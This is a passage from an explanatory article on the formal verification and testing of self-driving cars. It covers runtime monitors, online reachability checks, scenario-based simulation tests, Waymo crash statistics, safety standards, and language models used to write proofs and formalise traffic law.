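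The controllers' commands broke the rules in at most 4.7 per cent of the checks, but the car's motion departed from the model far more often. The table shows how often the motion check failed for the automatic controller with the lowest overall failure rate, the other automatic controllers and amateur human drivers.

| Course | Speed of best controller | Best controller | Other automatic controllers | Humans |
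|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight turns | 4 m/s | 4% | 7–19% | 21% |
| Medium turns | 6 m/s | 8% | 9–37% | 41% |
| Wide curves | 30 m/s | 66% | 66% (one could not finish) | 48% |

The car never violated the safety property. But on the fast course, even the best controller failed two-thirds of the motion checks, and each failure means the proof did not apply at that moment. Bohrer and colleagues conclude that well-tuned controllers came close to full compliance on every course, which is hard to reconcile with that failure rate. A wider tolerance would reduce the failures, but a tolerance of 1 metre is already too wide for a public road, where the car in the lane-weaving example crosses the line after 0.85 metres.

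### A new proof several times a second

ModelPlex and simplex rely on a proof completed before the journey. Online verification instead computes a new proof for each situation, using the vehicles and people the sensors detect. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes test drives of an early version at Carnegie Mellon University. The computation has to finish before the next control decision, typically within 10 to 100 milliseconds according to *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019).

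Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. Predict every place that each nearby road user could occupy over the next few seconds, allowing for measurement errors.
2. Take the first part of the motion that the ordinary planning software wants, and attach a fail-safe manoeuvre to it, such as braking or swerving onto the shoulder.
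3. Check that the car cannot enter any of the predicted places, even if noise and disturbances push it slightly off its path.
4. If the check succeeds, follow the new plan and store its fail-safe manoeuvre. If it fails, carry out the manoeuvre stored in the previous cycle.

The safety argument works by induction, like the one for RSS. The car starts at rest, which is safe. In each later cycle it either has a new verified plan or still has the old one, which already allowed for everything the other road users were permitted to do. The car can also fall back on the stored plan if the verification software crashes.

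The method verifies only a short part of the intended motion because the predicted regions grow quickly. Over a longer period, they could cover the whole road and make the car reject every plan. A few seconds later, new measurements rule out most of those possibilities, and the car can usually verify the next part.

The predictions initially assume that people obey certain rules, such as not reversing along a lane or driving into oncoming traffic. If someone breaks a rule, the software drops that assumption for that person. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting guarantee legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else behaves lawfully.

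A model that assumes lawful behaviour still needs numerical limits on how people move. The road tests in Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* assumed that pedestrians move no faster than 2 metres per second, as in the kerb example, and accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s². Under these limits, a person standing at the kerb needs at least 1.7 seconds to cover the 0.85 metres to a car's path, compared with 0.43 seconds without the acceleration limit. This removes many false alarms. However, someone who steps briskly off the kerb can accelerate faster than 0.6 m/s², and may already be in front of the car by the time the software corrects its assumption.

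#### Test drives and recorded traffic

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 test drives in a BMW 7 Series. For some, they wrote a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. In one drive, this planner accelerated the BMW to about 10 metres per second towards a foam car, and the fail-safe manoeuvre stopped it just short. In other drives, the BMW swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated car that had cut in, and into the next lane to avoid a foam pedestrian. The car stayed safe in every drive. Verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three drives they describe in detail.

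These scenes were simple, so the researchers also recorded four drives by a human in afternoon traffic, on a 17-kilometre route near Munich, and ran the software on the recordings. The software treated the driver's current steering and acceleration as the intended motion. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.6 per cent) failed and would have triggered a fail-safe manoeuvre. At four or five checks a second, this is about four failed checks a minute, although many came in quick succession.

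Pek and Althoff examined every intervention by hand and judged slightly under half justified. By their percentages, the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead in 26 cases, the sensor data were too uncertain in 18, and a pedestrian suddenly entered the road in 3. Of the 54 unjustified interventions, 33 occurred because the predictions did not include right-of-way rules, 14 because the optimisation software failed to find a manoeuvre, probably due to numerical errors, and 7 because a car turned into a parking area that was missing from the map. The longest unjustified intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30 per cent.

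This false-alarm rate is much lower than the kerb example would suggest, and it is the best evidence here that worst-case predictions can be compatible with ordinary driving. But the BMW did not brake in traffic, so the recordings cannot show how the driver behind would have reacted if the car had lost 30 per cent of its speed for no visible reason. Althoff reports in TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a press release about the 2020 study, that the safety module caused no loss of driving performance, but this result also comes from simulations.

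Because the check doesn't depend on how the planner works, researchers have begun to use it with language models. *SanDRA* (2025) has a language model suggest driving decisions and uses reachability analysis to find motions that carry them out within the traffic rules. It computes a fail-safe plan in parallel. The guarantee covers all behaviour by other road users consistent with the assumed rules, so a more capable planner does not broaden it.

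### Choosing assumptions that a car can check

In all of these methods, an engineer decides which assumptions to make. Seshia and colleagues propose that tools derive them during design. The tools would look for assumptions that guarantee the specification and that the car can check efficiently while driving. For a car that must keep its distance, these assumptions might concern traffic lights, the speeds of nearby vehicles and whether people are driving those vehicles. Ideally, they would also be as weak as possible, so that they hold on more roads, and simple enough to explain to a human operator.

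These aims conflict. "The brakes can deliver 4 m/s²" is close to the weakest assumption that makes a following distance of 78 metres safe, but a cruising car can't check it without braking. It can check "the road is dry and the temperature is above 5 degrees" with a rain sensor and a thermometer, but this assumption excludes many wet roads on which the car could brake hard enough, and it doesn't exclude spilled diesel. Seshia and colleagues report that their early work extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

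Instead of stopping when an assumption fails, a vehicle could choose actions that bring the observations back into line with the model. Fulton and colleagues discuss this approach, which seems to work when the errors are small and intermittent, but they consider it unprincipled. They would prefer the system to work out why its prediction was wrong, build a better model and generate a new controller with a new proof.

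An exploratory first version of such a system learns the effects of its own actions, and it produced far better safety constraints than those derived from the designers' initial model. It extends a system that learned to play Road Runner, an Atari video game. A car would have to learn its new model from the few seconds of unexpected behaviour that had invalidated the old one.

### Missed objects and late alarms

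Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, a plan that drives the car into her may pass the check.

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) describes monitors that allow for bounded sensor errors and for motors or brakes that don't do exactly what the controller commands. Where the car can't measure a quantity, the monitor infers what it can from how other quantities change over time. The monitors can handle a distance reading that is half a metre out, but not a person missing from the data altogether, because that error is not bounded.

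An alarm may also come too late. Ordinary software can often stop when it detects an error and let another program take over, but a moving car can't undo what has already happened. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a bad command is always recoverable, because the monitor replaces it before it reaches the brakes or steering. Their theorem about errors in the physical model is weaker, because it guarantees recovery if the fallback starts from the last state before the violation. The car has already left that state by the time the measurements reveal the violation.

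The wet-road crash in the following-distance example shows the difference. While the car cruises, every measurement agrees with the model. When the car ahead makes an emergency stop, the monitor can detect the weak braking within a fraction of a second. But the fallback is to brake as hard as possible, which the car is already doing, so the monitor doesn't prevent the crash.

A prediction monitor avoids this crash if its designer has allowed for wet-road braking, but the car must then keep the longer wet-road gap everywhere. Mitsch and Platzer say that some limit on how far reality can depart from the model is necessary. Without one, a monitor can only trigger the earliest possible reaction, with no guarantee that it will be enough.

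Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, used a simulation to measure the effect of late alarms. A delivery robot assumed that obstacles move at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and its monitor triggered braking if it observed a faster one within a certain radius. With a suitable radius, the monitor prevented collisions in some situations that the original proof did not cover. Collisions still occurred when the obstacle moved much faster than assumed. They also occurred when the radius was too small, even if the obstacle stayed within the assumed limit.

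The radius matters because the robot needs room to stop. Suppose the robot from the passive-safety example meets a cart coming towards it at 4 m/s, twice the speed its proof assumes. The robot takes a second to stop, and in that time it travels 1 metre and the cart travels 4. The monitor therefore has to raise the alarm while the two are at least 5 metres apart, but the proof requires a gap of only 3.6 metres.

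### Where the car can stop

Most fallbacks end by stopping the vehicle. This suits a delivery robot in a corridor, but a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway is itself a hazard.

Pek and Althoff's guarantee does not rule out rear-end collisions. While the car stays in its lane, their planner ignores the vehicles behind, because traffic law requires them to keep a safe distance. If a lorry driver fails to do so and hits the stopping car, its passengers may die even though the car counts as legally safe. Pek and Althoff describe the safe final state as a standstill "in dedicated areas", such as a hard shoulder. But getting there may involve crossing lanes, and Kobayashi and colleagues' proof for that manoeuvre assumes that the surrounding cars hold a constant speed.

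Gentler braking would give drivers behind more time to react, but *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) points out that a more comfortable fail-safe manoeuvre requires a longer prediction. From 30 metres per second, a car stops in 7.5 seconds when braking at 4 m/s² and in 15 seconds at 2 m/s². Over a longer prediction, the regions that other road users might occupy grow, so more checks fail, and the car drives more cautiously or has to use its fallback more often.

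Defenders reply that the car will rarely complete the fallback manoeuvre. In the Munich recordings, the software found a new verified plan soon after the longest unjustified intervention. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) also describes a design that depends less on a single fallback. Each component that proposes a driving behaviour, such as a lane change, must also supply a fail-safe plan, which a verifier checks against worst-case movements by other road users. If the behaviour fails or becomes too risky, the car still has the fail-safe plan in a lower layer.

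A fail-safe plan can also end with the car following another vehicle at a safe distance, as in Pek and Althoff's method. On a motorway, this is much better than stopping. The car can do this after a sudden cut-in or a failed attempt to plan a lane change, but not after its sensors fail, because it can no longer measure the distance. It then has to come to a stop using a plan it made while the sensors still worked, which accounts only for the vehicles they had detected.

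## Testing what cannot be modelled

A runtime monitor can only check assumptions that somebody has written down, and those may not cover a flooded lane. Proofs have the same limit. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) also found that nobody had proposed a way to verify a whole driving system. Developers therefore test the complete software in simulators, on closed tracks and on public roads.

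### Three tasks for a black box

Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its internal workings are unknown or too complex to reason about. A tester can still choose disturbances, such as the movements of other cars, and watch how the system responds in a simulator. Let x be a whole sequence of disturbances, p(x) its probability and f(x) the simulated run that results. Black-box validation then consists of three tasks:

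- Falsification: find any x for which f(x) violates the specification.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among all such x, find the one with the highest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation: calculate how likely it is that an x drawn at random from p leads to a violation.

Suppose the rear car in the following-distance example keeps a gap of 70 metres instead of 78 and always responds as slowly as the rules allow. It then hits the front car whenever the front car brakes harder than about 6.6 m/s². A falsifier might report a crash at 8 m/s², but if hard braking is rarer than gentle braking, the most likely crash is just above 6.6 m/s². That crash is more useful to an engineer because passengers would probably experience it first. The failure probability is the share of stops in which the front car brakes harder than 6.6 m/s².

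If that share is one in 10,000, a tester who samples stops at random needs about a million runs to see 100 crashes, enough to estimate the probability to within about 20 per cent. Importance sampling needs far fewer runs. The tester simulates hard braking in half of them and counts each crash as 1/5,000 of a crash to correct for making hard braking more common than it is. The estimate still depends on the figure of one in 10,000, and such figures are as hard to measure for drivers as for pedestrians at the kerb.

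Random search is also slow to find a first failure. Testers usually give the search a score to minimise, such as robustness, which measures how far a run is from violating the specification. If a car must stay more than 2.5 metres from a pedestrian and its closest approach is 4 metres, the run's robustness is 1.5. A negative value means a violation. The search can then try variations of the runs with the lowest scores.

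Tests guided by a badly chosen score produce useless failures. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn et al., 2026) describes software trained by trial and error to steer several ships into the path of a vessel with a collision-avoidance system. The score rewards interception but penalises abrupt changes of course, because a collision with a ship making impossible manoeuvres reveals little about the vessel being tested.

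### From the simulator to the track

Formal methods can still help describe the tests precisely. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used the Scenic program about the hesitating pedestrian to test whether failures in a simulator also happen in reality. In the program, a car turns right at a junction while the pedestrian crosses at 1 metre per second.

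The car was a Lincoln MKZ driven by Apollo 3.5, a version of Baidu's open-source driving software. The researchers built a digital copy of a test site in Concord, California, and ran 1,294 simulations there. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that draws test cases from a Scenic program and checks each run against a formula, which in this case required the car's centre to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's. About 2 per cent of the runs violated it. The unsafe cases followed no simple pattern, so a few hand-picked tests could easily have missed them.

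Fremont and colleagues then took seven cases to the real test site, where a pulley pulled a dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Marginally safe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The track tests reproduced 62.5 per cent of the simulated failures, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and 93.3 per cent of the simulated passes. These percentages are very rough. Even if the eight runs behind the failure figure were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 90 per cent, and those runs repeat only two cases. But the simulator clearly helped to choose the tests. Setting up took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half-day. If unsafe cases were as rare on the track as in the simulator, randomly chosen tests would have produced roughly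 one unsafe case in a full day of driving.

Individual runs often differed from the simulation. In one case, the simulated car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 metres. In five runs of another case, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

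To separate such errors from errors in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again with the timings they had recorded. They compared the simulated and real paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst mismatch between two paths and counts a metre or a second as 1. The mismatches were between 5 and 11, which they considered too large for a guarantee to carry over from the simulator to the road. Even identical simulations differed by 1.1 to 3.7 on average, because Apollo or its connection to the simulator did not behave the same way each time.

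The recordings also suggested why the car had failed. In the collision, Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another unsafe run, it wrongly predicted that she would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching its decision between yielding and going first. Those four were faults in decision-making, the part of the driving system that existing proofs handle best.

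### Scenarios from a model checker

A Scenic program covers one type of situation, which somebody has to think of first. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta) uses a model checker to work out how many different situations can arise.

The model has three cars on a three-lane motorway and advances in one-second steps. The car under test stays in the middle lane. The other two may accelerate, brake and change lanes freely within physical limits, but may not crash. A three-by-three grid around the test car describes where the other two are. A scenario consists of two arrangements in order, for example one car ahead on the left and the other alongside on the right, and later both directly in front.

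VIVAS uses the model checker to try to prove that this sequence can never happen. If it can happen, the model checker returns a counterexample that specifies every car's movements second by second. VIVAS turns this into instructions for the two other cars in the CARLA simulator, where the real driving software controls the test car. Goyal and colleagues selected 144 of the 4,096 sequences the grid allows. The model checker found a counterexample for each, in at most 22 minutes.

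A proof would need this model to include everything the real cars can do. VIVAS doesn't need this because a monitor checks each simulated run directly. If the model is inaccurate, the cars may fail to reach the planned arrangement, and the run then doesn't count towards coverage. The inaccuracy makes the tests less complete, but it can't cause the monitor to classify a crash as safe.

Goyal and colleagues ran each of four driving programs 1,728 times, covering every scenario in four kinds of weather and from three starting positions. They counted only crashes into a car in front.

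| Driving program | Scenarios reproduced (of 144) | Runs with a crash | Runs that missed the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 90 | 253 | 229 |
| TF++ | 86 | 228 | 230 |
| TCP | 64 | 19 | 1,020 |
| LAV | 35 | 222 | 743 |

Even with the best program, more than a third of the scenarios did not unfold as planned in the CARLA simulator. The model assumed a constant cruising speed, but the programs' speeds varied by up to 1 m/s. It also limited braking to 4.6 m/s², whereas some cars in CARLA braked at 15 m/s². The program TCP crashed least because it stopped whenever another car came up alongside, so its low crash count is a poor measure of how well it drives.

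The search still found crashes that a short list of tests could have missed. In one scenario, the two other cars cut in from either side, and InterFuser hit one of them on a rainy night but not in the other three kinds of weather. But all four programs drove at no more than 5 metres per second, which is very slow for a motorway. Weather in CARLA also affects only the cameras, not the tyres' grip, so these tests could not have found the wet-road crash in the following-distance example.

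### Passing the hard test and failing the easy one

Testers can generalise from a test to untested situations only if the software behaves consistently. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) defines two kinds of consistency that testers usually take for granted. An autopilot is rational if, whenever it passes a test, it would also pass every easier one. It is determinate if, whenever it completes a manoeuvre safely, it would also do so starting from any intermediate point. For example, if a determinate car brakes safely for an obstacle from 20 metres per second, it should also stop safely when a test begins halfway through the same braking.

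To test rationality, Li and colleagues needed situations they could rank by difficulty. They chose ones in which the autopilot must give way to a car approaching at the speed limit, while another car is stationary further along the autopilot's route. The test gets harder as either car gets closer. Beyond a certain point, the autopilot can no longer go first safely and has to wait.

Suppose the autopilot's car is stationary 10 metres from the point where the two routes cross. It can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 4 m/s², and the speed limit is 15 m/s. The car reaches the crossing point after 3.2 seconds at 6.3 m/s and then needs 5 metres to stop. If the cars' lengths are ignored, going first is safe only if the approaching car is at least 47 metres from the crossing point and the stationary car ahead is at least 5 metres beyond it. A rational autopilot that passes a test with the approaching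 car at 47 metres would also pass with it at 60, so a few tests near the limit would cover all the easier cases.

Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots this way. Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL have separate modules for tasks such as perception and planning. InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive rely on neural networks from end to end. The researchers tested each autopilot on a merge, a lane change and two types of intersection.

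The most common fault was to go first when there wasn't enough time. All eight autopilots did this in at least one type of situation. At intersections with yield signs, seven of them did it in 47.5 to 71.5 per cent of the tests. The researchers deliberately tested near the limit, where small errors matter most, so these figures are not crash rates for ordinary driving.

The irrational failures are rarer but undermine testing more, because they show that an autopilot can pass a hard test and then fail an easier one. Apollo and all four end-to-end autopilots failed this way, in 1.7 to 7.3 per cent of the tests in the affected situations. LMDrive also changed its behaviour for no good reason. It merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres away, but waited when there was a second car behind the first.

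If an autopilot fails easier tests at random, a tester can't infer much from its success in hard ones and has to try far more cases. Li and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees are impossible for current autopilots and recommend designing new ones to be rational and determinate. Their evidence is good for the eight autopilots they tested, but all eight are open research systems, and three showed no irrational failures. Commercial software may be more consistent, but outsiders can't easily check because companies rarely let them run such tests.

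Test results can also mislead because of how testers count them. In one earlier study that Li and colleagues cite, the other vehicles caused 151 of 192 simulated accidents. In another, 52 accidents involved only four different situations, with irrelevant vehicles added. The opposite error is to credit an autopilot for luck. If two cars approach a merge at the same speed and each occupies the danger zone from 5 metres before the merge point to 5 metres after it, they miss each other whenever their distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres, even if neither driver looks.

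### How many miles without a death

Driving on public roads avoids the gap between simulation and reality, but serious accidents are so rare that it takes an enormous distance to measure them. If deaths occur at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ, this probability must be no more than 5 per cent, so

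n = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven. To show that its rate is lower, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death, or about 474 million with one death. These figures hold only if the cars and the conditions stay the same, so strictly speaking the count starts again with every software update.

Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. Zhong and colleagues cite a figure of more than 11 billion miles of driving needed to show with 95 per cent confidence that a car is 20 per cent safer than the average driver. Over that distance, about 110 deaths would be expected with human drivers and 88 with the safer cars. Chance commonly shifts such totals by about 10, so a much shorter test could not reliably distinguish the two.

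By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about a fortieth of that distance. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. The human drivers' totals in the first two rows below are calculated from the published differences.

| Crashes | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
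|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Injury, at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Only a serious flaw in the comparison could explain differences this large. One possible flaw is that Waymo raises the figure for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, Waymo would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes. The comparison for serious injuries doesn't use the correction.

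An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study, *Rise of the machines*, counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which the researchers identified by reading the crash reports. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). Waymo's crash rate ranged from 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix to 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, except in Austin, where it was slightly higher on a small sample, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

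Neither comparison shows whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and its cars have not yet driven the 300 million miles that would be needed even if no one had died. The drop in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but the few crashes that kill people may differ from those that injure them.

Both comparisons also leave out freeways. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there, and that driverless cars often travel empty, which lowers the number of people who can be injured. Airbag deployments should depend less on how many people are on board, and Waymo also had 82 per cent fewer crashes in which airbags deployed. But good results on city streets don't show how the cars will handle closed freeway lanes, where Waymo's cars had repeated trouble in 2026.

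Li and colleagues argue that incidents per mile may be a superficial measure, because a car can cover long distances without meeting a difficult situation, and that the number of conflicts and their outcomes matter more. Comparing the cars with human drivers in the same areas partly answers this objection, because those drivers have easy miles too, but an average can still hide a dangerous weakness in rare conditions. Human drivers also tend to make mistakes independently, whereas a fault in shared software can affect many cars at once, as it did when seven Waymo cars drove into the same closed freeway lane in May.

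Crash statistics are also available only after the cars have been on the road. Waymo describes its data as retrospective and says it uses a safety case to assess whether its software is ready.

### What rules and standards ask for

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. A carmaker might claim that its car never runs into the vehicle ahead. It could support this with a proof of the following-distance rule, brake tests to check the braking rate the proof assumes, and recorded drives to check the accuracy of the distance sensor. Someone who disputes the claim can then ask which piece of evidence is weak.

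UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, is built around a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe. It lists topics that the argument must address but does not set a minimum mileage or a pass mark, or require a formal proof. ISO 34502, which also does not require a formal proof, describes how to test automated driving through scenarios. The scenarios cover disturbances to perception and vehicle control, as well as those caused by surrounding traffic. The standard uses a competent and careful human driver as a point of comparison.

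UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to document how they have made the system safe, but not to prove mathematically that it is. An approval authority or its technical service audits the documentation and has the car tested on a track and on the road. The UN's broader method for assessing automated driving adds simulation and post-approval monitoring, and it does not require a proof either.

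The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles also relies on documents, audits and tests. It sets an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may use other measures. By the same arithmetic, showing this from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at an average of 25 miles per hour. A manufacturer seeking approval for a new car can't have driven that far, so it has to rely largely on other evidence.

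In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the federal government doesn't approve driving software before it goes on the road. But NHTSA requires companies to report crashes. States can also require their own permits, which is how California barred Waymo from its freeways.

Some standards include formal verification as an option. ISO 26262, which covers failures of electronic systems in cars, recommends it for software units in the two highest risk classes. In aviation, DO-333, a supplement to the main software standard, allows manufacturers to replace some tests with formal methods. Both provisions apply to software with precise requirements, where proofs have also worked best elsewhere.

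Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, propose giving formal models a larger role. Regulators would approve a system for particular uses in particular places and extend the approval in stages, much as they do for new drugs. In their example, a delivery drone that loses its radio connection must land wherever it is, and might land on a delivery robot. The designers model the probability of losing the connection as an unknown parameter and calculate how the risk of landing on a robot depends on it. Tests in suburbs and cities then supply values for the parameter. If the risk is too high among tall concrete buildings, the approval can exclude the city, or the designers can have the drone land on rooftops.

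## Whether automated proof and modelling remove the obstacle

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written, computer-checked proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month. AI has made proofs much easier to find, which might help with verifying vehicles. But a proof about a vehicle also requires writing a model and showing that it fits the real vehicle and its surroundings. AI can draft models, though with many errors. It can't replace the measurements that show whether a model is accurate.

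### Finding the proof

The 2026 ARCH-COMP tested how much theorem provers can do without expert help (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on theorem proving, 2026). KeYmaera X attempted the problems both automatically and with proof scripts that experts had written for them.

| Problem set | Problems | Automatic, 2025 | Automatic, 2026 | With scripts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
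| Small design examples | 61 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Nonlinear continuous motion | 141 | 59 | 85 | 101 |
| Games against an opponent | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Case studies | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Automation improved a lot on nonlinear motion but made no progress on the case studies of trains, aircraft and ground robots, which are closest to real applications.

Experts mostly contribute ideas that the software doesn't find by itself, such as invariants. HHLPy, another such prover, verified that the water level in a tank stays between 190 and 1,100. It generated more than 690 conditions, and its solvers proved them all automatically. But no single invariant worked for the whole tank, so HHLPy's developers first had to split the motion into three modes, according to the state of the valve, and write invariants for each.

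Language models can now supply some of these ideas. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that connects GPT-5 to KeYmaera X. GPT-5 analyses the problem and proposes a proof script, which KeYmaera X runs. If the proof fails, GPT-5 summarises what went wrong and tries again. This procedure proved all five of the paper's case studies within a limit of eight runs and 24 dollars of calls to GPT-5, while KeYmaera X's own automation proved none. A human expert had taken three days to prove one of the five, about cooling a nuclear power plant.

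In another case study, a forest department must keep the numbers of prey, x, and predators, y, above set minimums. It can add animals but not remove them, and it never knows how long it will have to wait before it can add more. In between, the populations change as follows, where a, b, c and g are positive constants:

- dx/dt = ax − bxy
- dy/dt = cxy − gy

Both rates are zero when x = g/c and y = a/b. In the proof that GPT-5 found, the department tops up both populations to these values, and the populations then stay constant. This works if each population's starting size and minimum are no higher than the value it is topped up to. Expressing the argument in KeYmaera X's rules took a 49-line script.

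Five case studies are a small sample, and none involves road traffic. But GPT-5 came out in 2025, and newer models can probably do better. A language model's mistakes also matter little here, because KeYmaera X rejects any script that isn't a valid proof.

Reachability tools normally have no such safeguard, so their users have to trust complex numerical code. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) presents a checker that tests a tool's answer without relying on the tool. For each short time step, the tool supplies a formula for the motion and a margin of error. For example, given the equation dx/dt = x², a starting value z between 1 and 1.25, and a time step of 1/8, the tool might propose that x stays within 0.125 of z + z²t. The checker substitutes this range into the right-hand side of the equation and integrates, which gives a new margin from −0.047 to 0.082.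 Because the new margin fits inside the old one, a theorem guarantees that the true motion stays within the proposed range. The formula's actual error is at most about 0.036.

Qian and Platzer extracted 17 such certificates from three tools, using problems from past competitions. Their checker, written in Lean, confirmed all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow\* and JuliaReach, nearly always at the first time step. A rejection doesn't prove that the tool's answer is wrong, but these rejections exposed bugs that produce wrong reachable sets on other problems. The checker accepts only polynomial equations, so it can't yet check JuliaReach's proof for the 2026 car benchmark, which involves sines and cosines.

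### Writing the model

A prover works with whatever model and specification it is given, even if they describe the wrong problem. In *Scalable Automated Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems in Isabelle/HOL*, Huerta y Munive, Foster and colleagues (2024) demonstrate their software on an aircraft that must avoid another at the same altitude. Once they had supplied two invariants, automatic tools did much of the rest of the proof. The specification is x² + y² > 0, where x and y give the other aircraft's relative position. Both aircraft are modelled as points, so the formula only prevents them from being in exactly the same place and would allow their centres to pass a metre apart. This is harmless in a demonstration, but a real specification would have to include the size of the aircraft.

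Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, tested whether language models can write models of motion from English descriptions. They used 20 problems based on undergraduate physics. OpenAI's o3 produced a correct model for 70 per cent of them within five attempts, while the older GPT-4o managed 20 per cent. o3's best attempts at the other six problems may also have been right, but they were too complex for the checking software.

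One example shows that a modelling error can be small enough to fix by changing one instruction. Suppose a car covers half its route at 10 metres per second, then spends half of the remaining time at 20 and the other half at 30. Its average speed is about 14.3 metres per second. The faulty model defined the route's length as the distance the car covered, and allowed each stage to last zero seconds. A car that covers no distance in no time is consistent with any average speed, so the model would confirm both 14.3 and 1,000.

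The faulty model made its requirement trivially true, like the model in which the obstacle jumped out of the car's way. The checking software caught the error by comparing the model with the textbook's answer, but an engineer modelling a new vehicle in traffic has no such answer.

#### Translating traffic law

Language models also make many mistakes when translating traffic rules into formal logic. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, which used GPT-4 to translate rules into metric temporal logic with 73 per cent accuracy. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 20 rules from German court decisions about solid white lines into Prolog, a logic programming language. It got 11 or 12 right with simpler prompts. It got 15 right when it first had to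 describe the scene, including facts the rule leaves out (for example, that the line separates opposing traffic).

Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, used four language-model generators to translate 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, averaging 273 words each, into temporal logic. At first, all four formulas had the same meaning for only 25 per cent of the sections. Their software therefore looks for sequences of events that one formula allows and another forbids. Language models judge these sequences against the text of the law, and the generators revise their formulas. The formulas eventually converged in meaning for 107 of the 108 sections.

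One of the resulting formulas was trivially true. For each of the other 106, the researchers took one sequence of events that the formula forbids and judged whether the law also forbids it. They judged that it does in 89 cases, or 84 per cent. This test can detect a formula that forbids something legal, but not one that allows something illegal.

The formula for emergency vehicles has this second fault. Virginia drivers must pull over and stop for an approaching ambulance as quickly as conditions permit. The formula requires only that the car stop at the edge of the road at some later time, so a car that first blocks the ambulance for a mile still satisfies it.

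Saha and colleagues found that the main limitation was missing vocabulary. One law lists several kinds of aggressive driving, such as following too closely. The software had a term for aggressive driving in general but not for everything on the list, so it reduced the law to a rule that the car must never drive aggressively. An engineer still has to do the hard part of defining aggressive driving in terms of speeds and distances.

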